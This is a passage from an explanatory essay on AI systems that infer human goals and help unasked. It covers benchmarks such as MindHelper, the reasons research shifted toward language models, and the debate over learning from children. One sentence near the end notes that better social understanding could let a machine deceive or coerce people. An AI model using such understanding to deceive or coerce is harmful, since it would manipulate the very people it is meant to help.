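| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on the benchmark | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 0.2% |

People matched only a quarter of the annotated actions, but this reflects the scoring method more than their ability. In the apple example, the annotated actions were to walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. Someone who wrote "open the fridge, take the apple, give it to Alice" would match only one of the four, although the plan would get Alice the apple. Some models scored zero because they proposed actions that were not available, such as "scan()". The trained model's lead over GPT-4o must also come partly from learning the annotators' vocabulary, since it trained on four-fifths of the scenes.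 The models without such training did much worse than people under the same scoring, but they all date from 2025 or earlier, and the score doesn't measure how often their plans would have helped.

The follow-up benchmark, *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by carrying out the helper's actions. The helper watches the scene as it unfolds and can act at any time, and people then check on video whether it completed the task. The helper should wait as long as the person is managing, so David's false belief about the apple matters only once it stops him from finding the apple. The table shows how often each helper completed the task, how often it acted at the right time when someone needed help, and how often it stayed out of the way when nobody did.

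| Helper | Completed the task | Acted in time when needed | Did nothing when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.0% | 12.1% | 94.3% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| MindClaw | 14.4% | 35.7% | 99.9% |

The scores in the last column are high mostly because the models tend to do nothing. OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, never acted in any scene and so gets a perfect score there. Toddlers in the marker experiments mostly helped before the man had looked at them or spoken. None of these models helped nearly as readily, although they had some reason to be cautious, since they had to decide repeatedly whether to act and should nearly always have waited.

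MindClaw, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for the task, gives a language model one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. It also uses rules drawn from earlier successes and failures to help decide whether to update the tables, reason about the person, act or wait. The full system failed about six tasks in seven, but it completed none without the tables and only 3.1 per cent without the rules. The choice of language model for these decisions made little difference, since GPT-5.5 chose the right step 89.7 per cent of the time and the far smaller Qwen3-4B did so 88.8 per cent of the time. MindClaw's advantage therefore comes largely from the tables and rules.

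Judging help that someone else proposes seems to be easier. In *RobotEQ-Video* (September 2026), models watched videos and judged whether suggested robot actions would be proper. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5 and people scored 86.9. Deciding when to speak up is harder. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) found that 12 video models were poor at it in everyday scenes. A model can apparently recognise a good moment to help when a question points to it, but often misses it when it has to search a stream of video.

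Some of these failures may be caused by poor vision. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models visual puzzles that need almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in January 2026, scored 49.7 per cent, while adults scored 94.1 per cent. In a smaller comparison, the model also scored below six-year-olds. A helper that loses track of which hand holds the cup can't work out who needs it, however well it reasons about people. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92.5 per cent of the tasks in the text-only household test but 2.3 per cent in MindHelper, perhaps partly because the text-only test doesn't require vision.

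Nobody appears to have published a test of whether GPT-6 or any later model can work out how to help someone from video. The good results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 come from tests using written descriptions that already identified the objects, the people and what each person did.

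## Why language modelling drew more effort

The best results on helping in 2026 come from written tests, and most research effort has also gone into language. How much researchers have neglected early social reasoning depends on what counts as work on it.

### How large the gap is

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, counted papers about language models at 77 leading computer science conferences over six years. They used a language model to check every title and abstract, and it identified nearly one paper in ten as being about language models.

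| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 503 | 1,105 | 1,595 | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |

By 2024, such papers made up more than 60 per cent of those at the main language processing conferences and about 20 per cent at the main machine learning ones. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different method and found higher shares, which reached almost 80 per cent at a group of mostly language conferences and roughly 30 per cent among preprints in four AI categories.

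Nobody appears to have counted papers on goal inference or helping in the same way, and it would be hard to do because the subject has no agreed boundary. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* found no standard tasks or evaluation methods in 2023. It also states that social and emotional thinking gets less research than tasks such as recognising objects, but gives no figures. Some work belongs to both this subject and language modelling, such as AutoToM, which uses a language model for inverse planning. The size of the gap is therefore unknown, but there is little doubt that language modelling has drawn more research.

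Benchmark use suggests the same. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects published in 2020, soon appeared in the launch reports of most large language models. BIB came out a year later, and only a few teams besides its designers seem to have published scores on it.

Public funding is better documented. Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, paid for the Bayesian model that nearly solves BIB, and had its own version of the benchmark. In its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), DARPA asked for two kinds of system. One would learn from experience, as a child does, and match an 18-month-old by the end of the four-year programme. The other would learn by reading the Web and answer questions with the general knowledge of an average American adult. The call lists six areas of early knowledge, including one that covers theory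 of mind and social interaction. But the child-like system had to cover only objects, places and agents that pursue goals, so social reasoning had a limited place even in this programme.

DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), a budget document, lists $13.5 million for Machine Common Sense in 2019 and a planned $16.8 million for 2020. For Communicating With Computers, a programme on language, gesture and facial expression, it lists $16.0 million and $10.6 million for the same years. DARPA therefore did not clearly favour language over common sense in this budget. Both programmes were small compared with the $2 billion AI campaign that included Machine Common Sense, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018).

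Individual grants were smaller still. Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020) describes one four-year award from the programme to a team that included a machine-learning researcher, a roboticist and a psychologist. CBMM's *Making artificial intelligence more human* (2013) reports an earlier US National Science Foundation grant of $25 million to an MIT-based centre that drew on infant research. When DARPA (2022) announced results from Machine Common Sense, it highlighted robots that had learned to grasp objects, adapt to obstacles and change speed.

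Companies had far more to spend. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about 74 times the budget of Machine Common Sense for that year, although OpenAI was then also working on robots and video games. Xia and colleagues found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon led early publishing on language models, and that universities had largely overtaken them by 2024. Companies also did some work on social reasoning. ToMnet came from DeepMind, and IBM researchers worked on both AGENT and the Bayesian model for BIB.

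### Predicting drivers and pleasing users

Companies have invested heavily in predicting people's actions where their products depended on it. A self-driving car, for example, has to anticipate whether a pedestrian will step into the road. In 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo released more than 100,000 traffic scenes, about 570 hours in all, for a task in which a program sees one second of movement and predicts the next eight. The task tests action anticipation on real people, at a far larger scale than any benchmark in the infant tradition. But a self-driving car mostly has to keep out of a pedestrian's way, which does not require working out why the pedestrian is crossing.

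Chat assistants are the other large exception. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do what users intended. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that this network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

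Such an assistant helps people reach practical goals, and companies have since put enormous effort into improving that help. However, the user usually states the goal in words, and the assistant waits to be asked. The premise that social reasoning was neglected therefore holds only for inferring goals from what people do and helping without being asked.

### Data that contain the answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Training reduces the average penalty for poor predictions:

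L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word in position t, and T is the number of words. Everything in the formula except the model's probabilities comes from the text, so nobody has to label anything. GPT-3 was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Recordings of people helping each other are less useful to a machine that is learning to help. A film may show a child handing a man his marker, but not what he would have done if the child had waited or brought him a book. In an assistance game, the immediate value of a helper's action aᴿ in situation s depends on how the person responds:

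V(aᴿ) = Σ P(aᴴ | s, aᴿ) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The sum covers the person's possible responses aᴴ, but the film shows only one response to one action and seldom records θ, what the person wanted. To learn from its own attempts, a helper needs a partner who reacts to them. Real people are slow, and simulated people may behave differently from real ones, a difference that greatly affected Laidlaw and colleagues' helpers in Minecraft.

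The claim that this structural difference between the two problems steered researchers towards language is an inference, though some testimony supports it. After OpenAI closed its robotics team, the company's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2021 that it made rapid progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data had held its robotics back. The team had worked on skills such as solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, not on helping, but a household helper would face the same shortage.

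The shortage explains less about goal inference. An observer who only watches does not affect what happens, so the rest of a recording can be used to check a model's prediction, just as the next word is used to check a language model's. Waymo's scenes work this way, and so do BIB's training episodes, which a program can generate without limit. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* reports a criticism by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a 6-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. He was criticising the method's inefficiency, but the 32 million samples also show that researchers could produce as many artificial examples as they wanted, though they lacked recordings of real people whose goals they knew.

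### Cheap tests, steady gains and paying customers

Tests on text are easy to run. A program can mark multiple-choice answers automatically, so a team can retest its model after every change. In 2019, the Allen Institute for AI, whose question sets DARPA had chosen for the web-reading half of its programme, published Social IQa, a set of 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. People initially scored more than 20 percentage points above the language models. By 2021, a model called UNICORN had scored 83.2 per cent, closing most of that gap.

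Testing a helper with people takes much longer. The household and Minecraft studies each recruited only 10 to 16 participants, and somebody had to organise every session. The difference in effort is well documented, but its influence on what researchers chose to study is an inference. Few teams used BIB and AGENT, even though neither needs participants once built, which counts against that inference.

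The evidence is better for predictable improvement, at least as a reason for companies to invest. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss L falls smoothly as the number of its parameters N grows, provided it has enough data and training:

L(N) ≈ (N₀/N)^0.076

N₀ is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of about 16 per cent. This let companies estimate the gain from a larger model before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

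It is documented that companies used scaling laws to plan their models, although a lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability. Inverse planning had no comparable scaling curve because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, more realistic worlds require more engineering by hand. It is reasonable to infer that social reasoning lost support as a result.

Language products also found customers early. OpenAI began charging for access to GPT-3 in 2020, and the software company GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant for programmers, in June 2022. Home robots did much worse. Jibo, Mayfield Robotics and Anki, which all made small, friendly robots, had shut down or given up their products by the middle of 2019. But their robots could do very little housework, so these failures are weak evidence of how much demand there was for a capable helper.

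Commercial success probably accelerated a shift towards language models that had begun for other reasons. The number of papers on language models quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, and nearly all of those papers were written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The number then grew 3.5-fold in two years, so annual growth rose from about 59 to about 87 per cent.

The least supported explanation is that researchers left social reasoning alone because they expected it to come with language. Kosinski's report that GPT-3.5 passed tests from child psychology made this expectation more popular, but it appeared in 2023, when the shift was well under way. In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 per cent agreed, although the respondents had guessed that 47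 per cent would. The question was about language processing, so someone could have said no and still expected some social reasoning to emerge.

DARPA did not rely on that expectation either. It funded both systems that learn like a child and systems that learn by reading the Web, and it argued in its call for proposals that people leave most common sense unstated because it is obvious. If so, text would be a poor place to learn it.

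### Recording what a child sees

Some researchers hope to close the data gap with recordings from the child's own point of view. The best-known collection, SAYCam, contains 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed that a network could learn to link some words to objects from a small part of one child's experience. They trained it on 61 hours of the child's recordings, including the words spoken nearby. When given a word, the network chose the matching picture from four options 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

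Learning how objects behave was harder. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained the video model V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. As with BIB, the model's prediction error should be higher for the impossible one.

| Observer | Training video | Hours of video | Correct pairs |
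|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
| VideoMAE, a different design | Children's head cameras | A few hundred | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection | Over 1.73 million | 52% |
| People | – | – | 96% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither the child's viewpoint nor thousands of times more video made a clear difference. The models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate either factor. Su and colleagues point out that SAYCam covers only a fraction of what children see. A child awake for 12 hours a day has nearly 8,800 waking hours in two years, while SAYCam has fewer than 200 hours from any one child. Su and colleagues suggest adding information about the child's own movements, which a newer collection, BabyView, partly records.

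These tests covered physics, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of whether a model trained on head-camera video can infer goals. Such a test would also need Xu and Cai's check that the implausible event itself causes the model's surprise.

Recording both sides of an interaction may be more useful for social reasoning. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu studies families in a laboratory furnished as a flat, with nearly 30 cameras in the ceiling and walls. Parents and children wear eye trackers, and the recordings show where each person looks, what they do with their hands and what they say. In a study of shared picture-book reading, toddlers learned words more efficiently when they led by pointing than when they followed a parent's lead.

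This suggests a limit to learning from stored video. A child chooses what to look at and point to, and the parent responds, but a network trained on the recording cannot try a different action and see the response. The child's choices still seem to make the recording more useful for training. In 2018, Sven Bambach, Yu and colleagues found that networks trained on toddlers' views of toys recognised the toys better than networks trained on the parents' views of the same play sessions.

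Yu also helps lead a new $30 million centre, funded by the National Science Foundation, that will study robots living and working among people. The centre plans to record how people and robots adapt to each other in places such as homes, cafes and residences for older people. The recordings could provide the kind of data that artificial helpers lack, because they would include people's reactions to a machine's actions.

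Other researchers are building video world models, networks that predict or generate what happens next, in some cases after a chosen action. In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data.

A world model could in principle act as the missing partner by generating a person's reaction to whatever the helper does. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can move around in, but the company listed interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. A helper trained with generated people would also inherit any mistakes the world model makes about how people behave.

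### Was it a mistake?

In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that AI should build on abilities that appear early in childhood, including an intuitive grasp of objects and of other people's goals. They left open whether children are born with these abilities or learn them. In one of their examples, the Atari game Frostbite, DeepMind's network scored less than a tenth as much after about 924 hours of practice as a person did after two hours.

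In a published reply, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed that machines need models of the world, but thought machines should learn these themselves, with as little built in by hand as possible. Later results support them to some extent. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned its own model of each of 26 Atari games from the equivalent of two hours' practice per game. Its median score was above the human reference level, though its results varied widely between games.

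Building artificial agents on the foundations of infant social reasoning also requires knowing what infants understand. Lake and colleagues cited research on helpers and hinderers, but the ManyBabies consortium has since failed to find that research's best-known result, that infants prefer helpers. There is stronger evidence that infants attribute goals to others and expect them to act efficiently, and the Bayesian model's scores on BIB show that building these assumptions into an agent can work.

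The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasises how children learn more than what they know at the start. Gopnik (2025) compares large language models to writing and print, technologies that let people pass on information. She has used two old stories to explain the difference, most recently in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). One is about a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. The Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that this is "not the correct story" about current systems. In the other, travellers offer to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. She thinks the knowledge in a language model likewise comes from the people who wrote the text and rated the answers.

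She thinks the missing element is a learner that explores for itself while others look after it. In a lecture reported by UC Berkeley News (2026), she called being cared for part of "the secret of human intelligence". To get a machine to explore, she proposes rewarding it for gaining empowerment, which she says helps to capture how children explore and form theories. The helpers that increase empowerment use the same measure but apply it to somebody else.

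Gopnik's comparison of language models with print fits the first models better than those of 2026. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the models try actions and learn from the results. *Rethinking AI*, from UC Tech News, reports her objection that generative models lack a child's desire to solve problems. Because people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, this objection is harder to answer than her claim about where the models' knowledge comes from.

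Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that AI research had concentrated on machines that work alone or compete, and that cooperation should be a research aim of its own. The Overcooked agents that practised with copies of themselves and then worked badly with people illustrate the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation began work in 2021 with $15 million to support research on cooperation.

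Cooperation may not need a separate field if general models learn it anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol coordinated two agents well in the text-only household test, but no model has done nearly as well when it had to notice from video that someone needed help. Better social understanding can also help a machine deceive or coerce people as well as cooperate with them, a risk that Dafoe and colleagues discussed in a longer paper in 2020.

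Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the main argument for leaving out designed structure. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers made early progress by building what they knew about the problem into their systems. As computing power became cheaper, general methods of search and learning outperformed those systems. If early social reasoning follows the same course, general methods will also outperform systems that rely on lists of goals and hand-built planners.

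Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that the networks that had succeeded in vision also contained human design. Their designers built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks don't have to learn this from examples. Recent work on helping supports both men. AssistanceZero relies on search and learning, as Sutton would recommend, but it outperformed a more general method because its designers separated working out the goal from deciding what to do.

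In a 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver argued that data from people, which language models learn from, will not be enough, and that future agents must learn mainly from their own experience. This puts Sutton closer to Gopnik than the usual contrast between scaling up models and studying how children learn suggests, although he would not model the design of agents on infants.

Sutton and Dafoe could both be right, since Sutton's argument is about methods and Dafoe's is about aims. More computing power can make a machine better at whatever its training rewards, but someone has to decide to reward helping. Chat assistants became much more helpful once developers trained them on people's judgements of what was helpful. Nobody has yet invested as much in machines that watch people and help unasked, so it is unclear whether such help would need special foundations or only the same kind of effort.
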